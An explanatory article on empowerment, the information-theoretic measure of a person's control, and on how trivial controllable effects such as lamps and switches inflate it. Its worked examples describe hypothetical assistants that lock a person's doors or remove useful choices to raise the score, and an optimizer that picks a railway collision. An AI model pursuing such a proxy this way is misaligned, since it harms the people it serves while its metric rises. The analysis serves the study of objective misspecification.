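# Inflating Measured Human Empowerment with Trivial Control

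## What is empowerment, and why would an AI system maximize a person's?

In robotics and artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general motive for animals and robots with no particular task. Such an agent should move towards places where it can do many different things. Later researchers applied the measure to people. They suggest that an AI assistant should act to raise or protect the empowerment of the person it helps, and that it could do so without ever finding out what the person wants.

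### Actions, bits and channels

An agent (a person, an animal, or a robot) acts and senses in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a door, which changes the state of the world. The state is everything about the world at that moment, including which doors are open. The agent's sensors then pick up part of the new state. For example, someone in the kitchen perceives the kitchen but not the attic. The horizon is the number of steps to look ahead. With a horizon of three steps, we consider what the agent could bring about by the end of three actions.

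The rest of the definition comes from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair draw from four cards has 2 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0.

Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when one learns something else:

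I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose a visitor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press a doorbell. If the bell works, the mutual information between pressing and ringing is 1 bit. If the wire has snapped, it is 0.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A visitor who presses a perfect bell on only one occasion in ten sends about 0.47 bits per occasion. The bell's capacity is still 1 bit, because capacity doesn't depend on how often the visitor presses it. Capacity also has a direction, unlike mutual information. A barometer and a storm share the same information in both directions, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle, and capacity assumes that someone can set the input.

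Klyubin and colleagues treat the world itself as a wire that runs from an agent's actions back to its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that wire:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

A stands for a sequence of n actions, S for the sensor reading when the sequence ends, and p(a) for any random rule the agent might use to pick a sequence. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of 0, while one that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit. Many later writers replace the sensor reading with the state of the world, which has large consequences.

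### Counting reachable states

Without chance, the formula reduces to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. If every action sequence has exactly one result, then anyone who knows the sequence knows the result, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information is simply H(S). It remains to make H(S) as large as possible. The entropy of k possible results peaks at log₂ k, when all of them are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each result and choosing evenly among those sequences. So in a deterministic world

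E = log₂ (number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)

Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless grid of square cells. The agent can step left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences but reach only 13 different cells, since going left and then right ends in the same place as standing still, and empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In general, n steps reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences but reach only 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits.

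Walls lower empowerment by reducing the number of states an agent can reach. In a maze, an agent in a dead end can only stay or back out, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. At an open crossing it can stay or move in any of four directions, which gives 2.32 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of the reachable states adds one bit, whether from two to four or from a thousand to two thousand.

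Empowerment is less obvious to calculate when actions can fail. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a case with two options. Each produces its own outcome nine times in ten and otherwise ends in the same failure as the other. A panel with two buttons, one for each of two doors, could work this way. If the person presses each button half the time, the possible results (door one opens, door two opens, nothing happens) have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so H(S) is about 1.37 bits. Someone who knows which button the person pressed still doesn't know whether it worked, so H(S|A) is about 0.47 bits. By symmetry, no other mix of presses gives a larger difference between the two, so the person's empowerment is that difference, 0.90 bits.

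If the fault instead makes one press in ten open the wrong door, each button still works as often as before, but empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. Either door may now open after either button, so seeing which door opened is weaker evidence of which button was pressed.

| How the two buttons behave | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Uncertainty left for someone who knows the button (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
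|---|---|---|---|
| Each always opens its own door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One press in ten does nothing | 1.37 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| One press in ten opens the wrong door | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Either door opens at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Lopsided cases have no such shortcut, so researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from 1972. It starts with all actions equally likely, compares each action's results with the average, gives more probability to the actions whose results differ most from it, and repeats until the value settles.

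### What someone could do, as against what they do

The maximum in the formula ranges over everything the agent might do, so empowerment measures potential influence. A woman who spends the whole day in her armchair, in a house with every door unlocked, has as much empowerment in that chair as she would if she were about to walk through all of them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of a cliff. An agent may like to stand where it could jump off, for the sake of the extra option, and still never jump, because the fall would leave it with few options or none. (If it might slip, it keeps a little further back.)

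The random mix of actions that attains the maximum is likewise only a way to score a state, and the agent isn't expected to act that way. The simplest empowerment maximizer scores each state it could move to next and heads for the one with the highest score. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment does the same, but uses the person's score instead of its own.

### A motive without a task

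Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that leaves out what the agent is trying to do because of a problem with utility functions, the scores an adaptive system uses to rank situations. Designers usually write these functions by hand for one machine and one task, and have to start again for the next. Evolution has a related difficulty, since survival and offspring give an animal very sparse feedback on how it is doing. Klyubin and colleagues also noticed the same kind of striving in chimpanzees competing for rank, people competing for money, and Othello players competing for mobility, the number of moves open to them. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open and without working out how the rest of their lives would go with and without it.

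The measure therefore had to be local, universal and independent of any task. Local means that an agent needs to know only how its actions affect its own near future, so it could in principle act on the measure without a map of the world or a long history. Universal means that the same formula covers the sugar around a bacterium, standing in a group and money in the bank, and still gives comparable values after the agent gains a limb or loses an eye. Independent of any task means that the calculation includes no goal or reward. Information theory appealed to Klyubin and colleagues chiefly because the result does not depend "on the task or on the 'meaning' of various actions or states".

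Empowerment has worked surprisingly well as a motive for machines given no other goal. Researchers have used it to make simulated agents balance a pendulum and steady a bicycle without rewarding them for either. This works because an agent that has fallen over can do less. The agents also need no special penalty for dying, because a dead agent has an empowerment of 0.

But the original advice came with a condition: "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Under that condition, empowerment breaks ties for an agent that has no better reason to choose one action over another. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximizer will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state offers few options.

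### From the agent's own options to somebody else's

An assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions, then helps with that goal, can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two causes: the person may not act as the assistant's model assumes, or their real goal may not be among those the assistant considers. In one illustration, a robot operates four doors, A to D. The person is heading for C, but the robot guesses B, leaving the person in front of a closed door. A robot trying to increase the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would not open A or D, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so neither would let the person reach a new state.

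Better inference of people's goals would not remove the whole difficulty. Myers, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) that people may not know their own goals, or may change them. Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), reject channel capacity as a measure of human power but agree with its supporters on this point. They cite work arguing that human goals keep changing, that an observer cannot pin them down, and that any prediction of them stays uncertain. An assistant that doesn't guess a person's goals at least avoids the harm that can come from acting forcefully on a wrong guess.

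There is also a reason to keep a person's options open even when their goals are easy to infer. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Both get the person there, but only clearing the path lets them choose where to go. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studies how empowerment-maximizing assistants affect bystanders, describes the appeal of maximizing a person's influence as intuitive, because the assistant should help them reach as many future states as possible without having to infer which ones they want.

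The claim that a person who can reach more states is better able to get what they want needs an argument, and Myers and colleagues come closest to proving it. They assume that the person acts roughly rationally for some reward, that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world, and that the person could reach every state given unlimited time. Then, over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward has a lower bound that rises with empowerment as Myers and colleagues define it. The uniform spread is a strong assumption, because it makes an odd arrangement of books on a shelf as likely to be someone's goal as recovery from an illness. If people's goals were spread that way, the number of states they can reach would be a fair guide to their ability to get what they want.

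### The proposals

Salge and Polani framed the early proposal around Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which forbid harm to humans, require obedience and, after those, self-preservation. Since robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", Salge and Polani replace the laws with three capacities that a robot should keep high: from the human's actions to the human's sensors, from the human's actions to the robot's sensors (which keeps the robot responsive), and from the robot's actions to its own sensors. They treat these goals as secondary to the robot's main job. They concede that the horizon is a weakness, because a robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet but would count only the options lost under an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage later.

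Du and colleagues propose adding human empowerment to the assistant's existing reward, as R = R_original + c × E_human. The weight c sets how much the person's options count relative to the original reward. For trials with real users, they replaced the capacity with a proxy that is easier to compute.

The boldest version comes from Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argues that nearly every long-term goal calls for the same intermediate things, such as health, wealth and knowledge, so a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". This version almost drops the condition that everything else be equal. Cannell does see a problem with the definition. A person could type some string of text that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive capacity calculation treats that money as practically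 theirs. Cannell expects workable approximations to count only what a person could feasibly do.

Myers and colleagues measure empowerment from actual behavior rather than pure potential. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the actual behavior of the person and the assistant, summed over time with less weight on the distant future. This measure is easier to estimate from data, though it still doesn't include a goal.

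*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models that help programmers write code. It proposes that the assistant should fill in text that a model can easily predict and stop where the next words become uncertain, because the programmer has a real decision to make there. Typing boilerplate gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant writes it.

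These proposals give empowerment different roles, from a secondary guideline in Salge and Polani to nearly the entire objective in Cannell, but all of them calculate it without considering the person's goals. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of a person's ability to attain goals, which they regard as a key part of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a study of how people lose control to an AI adviser, uses empowerment only as a sanity check, on the ground that a loss in bits does not measure what the person "can still attain by their own lights".

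The formula has no term for whether a person cares about an effect. A reliable and distinguishable effect of their actions therefore raises the total just as a useful one does, even if it serves none of the goals they might hold. Such an effect is called a trivial channel. An assistant that maximizes the total can raise it with switches, lights and displays while the person's consequential control, their ability to bring about outcomes they care about, stays flat or shrinks.

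## Why do trivial effects count as much as important ones?

### Renaming the outcomes

Channel capacity depends only on how likely each outcome is after each action. If a lamp's switch always works, a person can turn the lamp on or leave it off, so there are two distinguishable outcomes and the capacity is 1 bit. The same person can swallow a pill or leave it in its box, and the capacity is again 1 bit. Swapping the names "lamp on" and "medicine taken" changes no number in the calculation, because the entropy formula adds up terms that depend only on p(x), the probability of outcome x.

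Salge and colleagues use a version of this property for continuous sensors. Shifting, rotating or rescaling all of an agent's readings doesn't change the mutual information. Engineers want this, since a robot arm shouldn't become more empowered when someone records its position in millimetres instead of inches. But it also means that the measure doesn't reflect the size of a change. A button that moves one dollar into a person's account and a button that moves a million dollars are each worth 1 bit, as long as both always work and the person can read the balance.

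The measure also ignores whether an action has the effect the person expects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an example from interface research in which randomly shuffling which key does what leaves the mutual information between the user's commands and the next state unchanged. If the key for "call a doctor" now plays music, the user has lost no bits as long as some other key calls the doctor.

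Reliability does affect the score, and it often lowers the score of important outcomes. Suppose nobody recovers from a disease untreated, and a drug cures half of the people who take it. An observer who sees a recovery knows that the patient took the drug, but one who sees no recovery can't tell whether the patient took it. The capacity is greatest when two in five patients take the drug. One in five then recovers, so the entropy of recovery is 0.72 bits, and knowing whether the patient took the drug reduces the uncertainty to 0.40 bits on average. The difference is 0.32 bits, so the choice to take a drug that may save the person's life scores less than a third as much as the lamp. Health, work and friendship all depend partly on luck and on other people, while a lamp nearly always responds to its switch.

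### Adding up the channels

Two channels are independent if the person can set both and neither disturbs the other. In a world without chance, the numbers of possible results multiply. Someone who can bring about any of 8 results in one channel and any of 4 in the other can bring about 32 combinations. Since log₂ 32 = log₂ 8 + log₂ 4, the total in bits is the sum of the bits from each channel.

The capacities of noisy channels also add. The person can use the best random mix of inputs for each channel separately, so the joint capacity is at least the sum of the two. It is also at most the sum, because the uncertainty about both results together is never greater than the sum of the separate uncertainties, and once we know the inputs, the noise in one channel is independent of the noise in the other. A trivial channel therefore adds its full capacity to the total, whatever the person could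 already do.

For example, suppose a man lives alone in a house run by an assistant. That day he can visit a clinic or stay at home, take his medicine or not, and call his daughter or not. These choices are independent, so he can reach 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures that differ in ways he cares about, which is 3 bits. The assistant then installs ten lamps, each with its own switch, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns and add 10 bits. It also locks the front door, which rules out the clinic and leaves four of the eight futures. The man can now bring about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 distinguishable states. His empowerment has risen from 3 bits to 12, while his consequential control has fallen from 3 bits to 2.

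| The house | Futures he cares about | Lamp patterns | Empowerment (bits) | Consequential control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamps, door open | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten lamps, door open | 8 | 1,024 | 13 | 3 |
| Ten lamps, door locked | 4 | 1,024 | 12 | 2 |
| Ten lamps, none of his three choices left | 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 0 |

One lamp makes up for the locked door, and three lamps would make up for the loss of all three choices. So few lamps are enough because, on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of futures someone cares about subtracts only 1 bit.

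An assistant that could do both would install the lamps and leave the door open, since 13 bits is more than 12. It has a reason to give up the door only if the door and the lamps require the same limited resource, such as money or the assistant's attention. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a maximizer facing such a choice can prefer the trivial control.

Measured empowerment can be inflated so much because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. Someone may care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. A person pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of capacity, however much is available. If each of the man's eight futures is a possible goal, he needs 3 bits to pick one out, and the other 10 bits in the house with the open door don't help him reach it.

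### Does he have time to flip all the switches?

The figure of 12 bits assumes that the man can set everything within the horizon. With a shorter horizon he can reach fewer combinations. Suppose each step lets him either flip one lamp or change one of his choices about the clinic, the medicine and the call. Before the assistant's changes he can alter three things. Afterwards he can alter twelve, ten of which are lamps. With one step he can leave everything alone or alter one of the twelve, which makes 13 states and 3.70 bits.

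| Steps in the horizon | Empowerment before (bits) | Empowerment after (bits) | Consequential control after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 6.30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 8.22 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 10.63 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |

A short horizon reduces the inflation, but even with a single step, the measure goes up while the man's consequential control goes down. A longer horizon widens this gap because he soon uses up his three real choices but not the lamps.

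### Why trivial channels are cheap

The assistant can give the man another bit of empowerment by buying a lamp that he can switch on or off, but to give him another bit of consequential control, it has to find one more independent choice that matters to him, such as whether to accept a job.

The laws of physics allow a bit of control to take very little energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring machines by their empowerment per joule. They use Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for each bit that a system reliably stores and reuses, as a rough yardstick for control as well. At room temperature, this minimum allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, and they note that real machines fall far short of that. They intend empowerment per joule for comparing the efficiency of machines. Using it as an assistant's goal would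 make the problem worse, because an indicator light uses far less energy than a powered wheelchair.

Cost also enters the formula directly when actions are continuous, like turning a dial or pushing a lever. Salge and colleagues show that without noise such a channel can have infinite capacity, because a perfectly exact dial can pass on a number with endlessly many digits. They therefore assume that random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution blurs the result. They also limit the power P, the average squared size of the action, since otherwise the person could push hard enough to drown out any noise. With one unit of noise, the capacity is

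C = ½ log₂(1 + P)

A person who puts a power budget of 15 into one channel gets ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. If they spread it evenly over fifteen channels, each has a power of 1 and carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 7.5 bits.

| Number of equal channels | Power in each | Bits in each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.29 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
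| 60 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9.66 |

Spreading power over many weak channels yields more bits because the logarithm climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The first unit of power in a channel adds half a bit, but the fifteenth adds less than 0.05 bits. If the channels are equally good, putting power into an unused one always adds more than putting the same amount into one already in use. However many channels the person has, though, a total power of 15 can't give more than about 10.8 bits, because a very weak channel carries information roughly in proportion to its power, so splitting that power further adds almost nothing.

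Channels in a real house are not equally good. Researchers find the best way to split power among them with a method called water-filling. It gives power to the channel with the best return until that return drops to the level of the next-best channel, then gives power to both, and so on until the power budget is used up. Both *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still calculate empowerment this way. Salge and colleagues point out that some channels may get no power.

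This can remove a useful channel from the score. Suppose a person has a stiff lever that does something useful but needs ten times as much power as an ordinary dial for the same effect. With a power budget of 15 units, the lever alone gives ½ log₂ 2.5 = 0.66 bits. If the assistant adds one trivial dial, the best split gives the dial 12 units and the lever 3, for a total of 2.04 bits. If it adds a second trivial dial, each dial gets 7.5 units and the lever gets none. The total is then 3.09 bits, and taking the lever away would not change it.

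The example depends on the two dials and the lever sharing one budget. Salge and colleagues say they chose this kind of limit because it makes the problem solvable, but that a fixed range for each actuator would often be more realistic. With fixed ranges, the channels wouldn't compete, so the trivial dials would still add to the score but without reducing the lever's contribution.

The size of the power budget matters too. Salge and colleagues found that giving a simulated pendulum more power could reverse which of two positions had the higher empowerment. A state with one very responsive channel does best when power is low, but a state with several moderately responsive channels can overtake it when power is plentiful. On this measure, a person with strong tools therefore has more to gain from extra channels.

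### A ceiling set by the person's own actions

An assistant can't raise empowerment indefinitely by hanging up more lamps. The person's actions have to be different from each other before their effects can be, so capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. For T steps with a choice of |A| actions at each step,

E ≤ T log₂ |A|

Someone with a four-button remote control and a horizon of three steps can enter 4³ = 64 sequences. Their empowerment through the remote is therefore at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, no matter how many lamps are in the house.

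Using eight buttons instead of four raises the ceiling from 6 bits to 9. Keeping the original four buttons but lengthening the horizon to six steps raises it to 12 bits. If the designers fixed the horizon in seconds, faster devices would also raise the ceiling, because more button presses would fit into the same time.

The assistant may not need to raise the ceiling at all, because people are usually well below it. In the open grid of the previous section, the 3,125 sequences of five steps would allow 11.61 bits, but the agent has only 5.93. An assistant could fill that gap with a screen that shows the last five moves. Two routes to the same cell would then leave different pictures behind, every sequence would have its own result, and empowerment would nearly double. The agent still couldn't reach a single new cell. (Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses all its past actions,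 and warn that the measure then becomes equally high everywhere and stops being informative.)

In a simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, which Salge and colleagues review, an agent shares a grid with a box that it can see and push. The agent has no use for the box, but its empowerment is higher near the box because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places.

### Random screens and dead buttons

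Variation that a person can't influence doesn't raise their empowerment. A television that switches at random among 1,024 equally likely pictures, whatever anyone does, adds 10 bits to H(S). It also adds 10 bits to H(S|A), because knowing what the person did doesn't help predict the picture. The two cancel, so the television adds nothing to empowerment. If the random changes also hid something the person had done, they would lower empowerment.

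Empowerment handles noise much better than some other motives for machines without a task. Curiosity-driven agents often receive a reward when their predictions are wrong, because errors are supposed to lead them to things they haven't learned yet. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces a flaw in this idea back to its first versions in the early 1990s. Pure noise is unpredictable, so the errors and the reward never stop. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a noisy television in a maze. The agents learned to reach the maze's reward far more slowly, although some eventually did so consistently. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells of a 30 × 30 grid show 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. These flips wouldn't add to an agent's empowerment,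 but no amount of training can bring the prediction error in those cells below a fixed level.

The case is harder when the agent has a remote control for the television. In the tests in *CIG* (2026), for instance, the floor changes to new random colors whenever the agent performs a particular action. The agent controls when the colors change but not which colors appear. This adds only a little empowerment. Suppose a person has one button that replaces the current picture with a random one out of 1,024. An observer can almost always tell whether the person pressed the button by whether the picture changed, but can't learn anything more, so the capacity is about 0.99 bits.

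If the remote let the person choose the picture, the same television would add 10 bits of empowerment. A curious agent would soon lose interest in it, since a television that always shows the chosen picture is easy to predict. An empowerment maximizer, by contrast, is drawn to large numbers of controllable effects, even pointless ones, and not to noise.

A button that does nothing has no value for an empowerment maximizer. In an environment where some actions have no effect, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count those actions together with waiting, because the result is the same. A second switch that does the same thing to the same lamp also adds nothing, so an assistant can't inflate the true measure by adding fake buttons.

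An assistant may still inflate its own estimate of empowerment, because it calculates that estimate from a model of the world, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model skews the result. If the model's predictions about a button are uncertain, the assistant will usually underestimate how much control the button gives. But if the model wrongly predicts with high confidence that a dead button controls a lamp, the assistant will count a bit of control that doesn't exist.

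Too little data can also inflate measured empowerment. Suppose an assistant tries each of 16 buttons that do nothing, and reads a very precise thermometer after each press. The temperature drifts slightly between presses, so the assistant gets 16 different readings and may conclude that each button sets its own temperature. It would then estimate an empowerment of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, when the true value is 0. Salge and colleagues describe this error as a common result of sorting too few samples into too many categories. Coarser readings and many more presses of each button would bring the estimate closer to 0.

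## Would a maximizer give up useful control to gain trivial control?

### Seven switches or four doors

A maximizer would give up useful control for trivial control in a small world that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built to show this. A person stands in a hall with N rooms leading off it and might want to enter any one of them. The hall also has a board of m switches, all off at the start. At each step the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait, and anyone who enters a room stays there. The assistant doesn't know which room the person wants. It can only either make the switches work and lock every door, or unlock the doors and disconnect the switches.

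Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through an example with 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 steps. Nothing in it happens by chance, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different histories the person can produce. A history includes every state the person passes through, not just the last one.

With the switches on, the person can flip any of the seven or leave the board alone, which makes eight possibilities at each step. Trying a locked door has the same result as waiting, so it adds nothing. Comparing the board before and after a step shows which of the eight the person chose, so no two sequences of choices produce the same history. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, so empowerment is 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits, even though the person can't enter any room.

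With the doors unlocked, the person can enter any of four rooms at the first, second or third step. That makes 12 possible histories, and staying in the hall throughout is the thirteenth. Empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, and the person can always reach the room they want in one step.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore locks the doors. This raises the score by 5.30 bits, but the person, who could attain every goal before, can no longer attain any.

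### How many switches does it take?

In general, the board allows (m + 1)ᵀ histories over T steps and the doors allow NT + 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the board wins at every horizon if there is at least one more switch than there are goals, so m ≥ N + 1. The proof uses Bernoulli's inequality, which says that (1 + x)ᵀ is at least 1 + Tx when x is positive and T is a whole number of steps. (Multiplying out the left side gives 1 + Tx plus other terms, none of them negative.) If m is at least N + 1, then m + 1 is at least 1 + (N + 1), and so

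(m + 1)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) = (NT + 1) + T > NT + 1

This many switches is always enough, but usually fewer will do. With four rooms and one step, the board needs five switches, because four would only tie. With three steps, two switches are enough, since they allow 3³ = 27 histories and four unlocked doors allow only 13. With five or more steps, one switch is enough. At five steps, it allows 32 histories, compared with 21 for the doors.

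The preprint is dated November 2026, so nobody has had long to examine it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, carried out the derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code, while one human author steered the work. Fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini then looked for mistakes. The arithmetic above is enough to check this proposition, and the two counts and the threshold are correct.

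The dead-end rooms do bias the comparison in favor of the board, because a person who enters one can do nothing more. If people could walk from room to room instead, someone who entered one of the four rooms at the first step would have four options at each of the other two steps (stay, or move to one of the other three rooms), which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories. Entering at the second step gives 16, entering at the third gives 4, and never entering gives 1. The total is 85 histories, or 6.41 bits, still well below 9. The threshold also still holds, because the doors would offer at most N + 1 options at each step and the board offers at least N + 2.

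### Counting only where the person ends up

Klyubin and colleagues' definition uses only the end of the action sequence, and *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) also uses the final state in its main text. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues chose whole histories because that is the most generous way to count a person's influence. They point out that their result doesn't depend on whether the person can react to events along the way, but that is a separate question from whether to measure influence over the whole history or only the final state.

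If only the final state counts, the order in which the person flips switches doesn't matter, and flipping a switch twice is the same as leaving it alone. After three steps, the person can have changed no switches (1 way), one (7 ways), two (21 ways) or three (35 ways), which gives 64 possible boards, or 6 bits. With the doors unlocked, the person ends up in one of four rooms or in the hall, which gives 5 possible states, or 2.32 bits.

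| What the measure counts | Switches on | Doors unlocked | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole histories, dead-end rooms | 512 (9.00 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) | 5.30 |
| Whole histories, free movement between rooms | 512 (9.00 bits) | 85 (6.41 bits) | 2.59 |
| Final states only | 64 (6.00 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3.68 |

The assistant still locks the doors, and N + 1 switches are still enough at any horizon, because a single step already gives N + 2 possible switch patterns, compared with N + 1 places the person could be. But part of the original margin comes from counting histories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the margin grows without limit as either the switches or the steps increase. When final states are counted instead, it grows without limit only with the number of switches. Seven switches have 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so their score can't exceed 7 bits however long the person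 flips them, and a single switch never scores higher than four doors.

### From attaining goals to empowerment

The switch-board is one half of a more general result about how empowerment relates to attaining goals. The link between them is goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer of events would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ E

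G is the person's goal, ξ is the history of events, A is the person's actions, and E is their empowerment. I(G;ξ) is goal revelation, and B is a minimum that follows from how likely the person is to attain each goal.

In the inequality on the right, I(A→ξ) is the influence that the person's real, goal-seeking behavior has on events. The arrow means that the measure counts only information that flows from actions to later events. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of acting, including the person's real behavior, so I(A→ξ) can't exceed it.

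The middle inequality holds because the goal can reach the world only through the person's actions. Neither the world nor the assistant knows the goal, so events can't reveal more about it than the actions put into them. In symbols,

I(A→ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(A→ξ|G)

where the last term is the influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of dithering or trying things at random. It can't be negative.

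For the inequality on the left, imagine that the observer guesses the person's goal by looking at which goal came true. If the person attains their goal with an average probability of c, the guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a rate of right guesses into a minimum number of bits:

B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

Here h(c) is the entropy of whether the guess is right. The formula applies when c is at least 1/N, the success rate of blind guessing. B is 0 for smaller c. With four goals, a person who always succeeds reveals 2 bits. Someone who succeeds nine times in ten reveals at least 1.37 bits, and someone who succeeds half the time reveals at least 0.21. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues feed Heitzig and Potham's individual power into the formula instead of a plain average. This can only lower c, so the minimum still holds.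 They assume that no history satisfies two goals at once and that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely.

These steps are correct too. For the hall with four rooms, they give the following values.

| Setting | Minimum from attainment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Influence used (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Doors unlocked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |

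With the switches on, a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying a locked door and uses none of the 9 bits. The person could flip switches to signal which room they wanted, but this would give an observer at most 2 bits, and the door would stay locked. With the doors unlocked, the unused 1.70 bits are the person's ability to enter a room later than they need to, or not at all.

The chain gives guarantees in one direction only. If a person can attain any of four goals with certainty, their empowerment must be at least 2 bits, but no amount of empowerment guarantees that they can attain even one goal. Goal revelation doesn't guarantee it either, since a scrambled interface that always opens the wrong door can still reveal which door the person wanted. Low empowerment does limit attainment, however. Someone with only 1 bit can't attain four such goals with an average probability above about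 81%, because that would require more than 1 bit.

### When would the two kinds of control compete?

The proof shows that such a world exists, but not how often a real assistant would face the same choice. The assistant in the hall has no setting that leaves everything on. If it had one, and the person could still reach the switches from inside a room, there would be 1,280 possible histories, or 10.32 bits. In 512 of them, the person never enters a room. In the other 4 × 3 × 8 × 8 = 768, they enter one of four rooms at one of three steps and use the board at the other two. A maximizer would choose this setting over the board alone, and the person would keep every goal.

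Useful and trivial control compete only when they draw on the same scarce resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a general version of this tradeoff. People care about several attributes of the world, a designer rewards the machine for only some of them, and limited resources mean that more of one attribute requires less of another. If the machine's optimization converges, it leaves every unrewarded attribute at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute.

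Their example is a service that recommends content. Its value to the designer is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. If no attribute can go below 0, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine rewarded only for the sum of the first two would raise each of those to 7.07 and leave the others at 0, for a total of 14.1.

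Empowerment doesn't fit this model exactly, because it also counts useful control, giving each bit the same weight as a bit of trivial control. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant criticism by Neth: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only scores that omit some attributes, but a score might respond to all of them in an oversimplified way. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which some scores of that kind still lead to the worst possible outcome. In another of their examples, a machine controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. Its score matches the human one on three settings but ranks the fourth, a collision, highest, so a powerful enough optimizer would choose the collision. Like the switch-board example, these results prove that bad cases exist.

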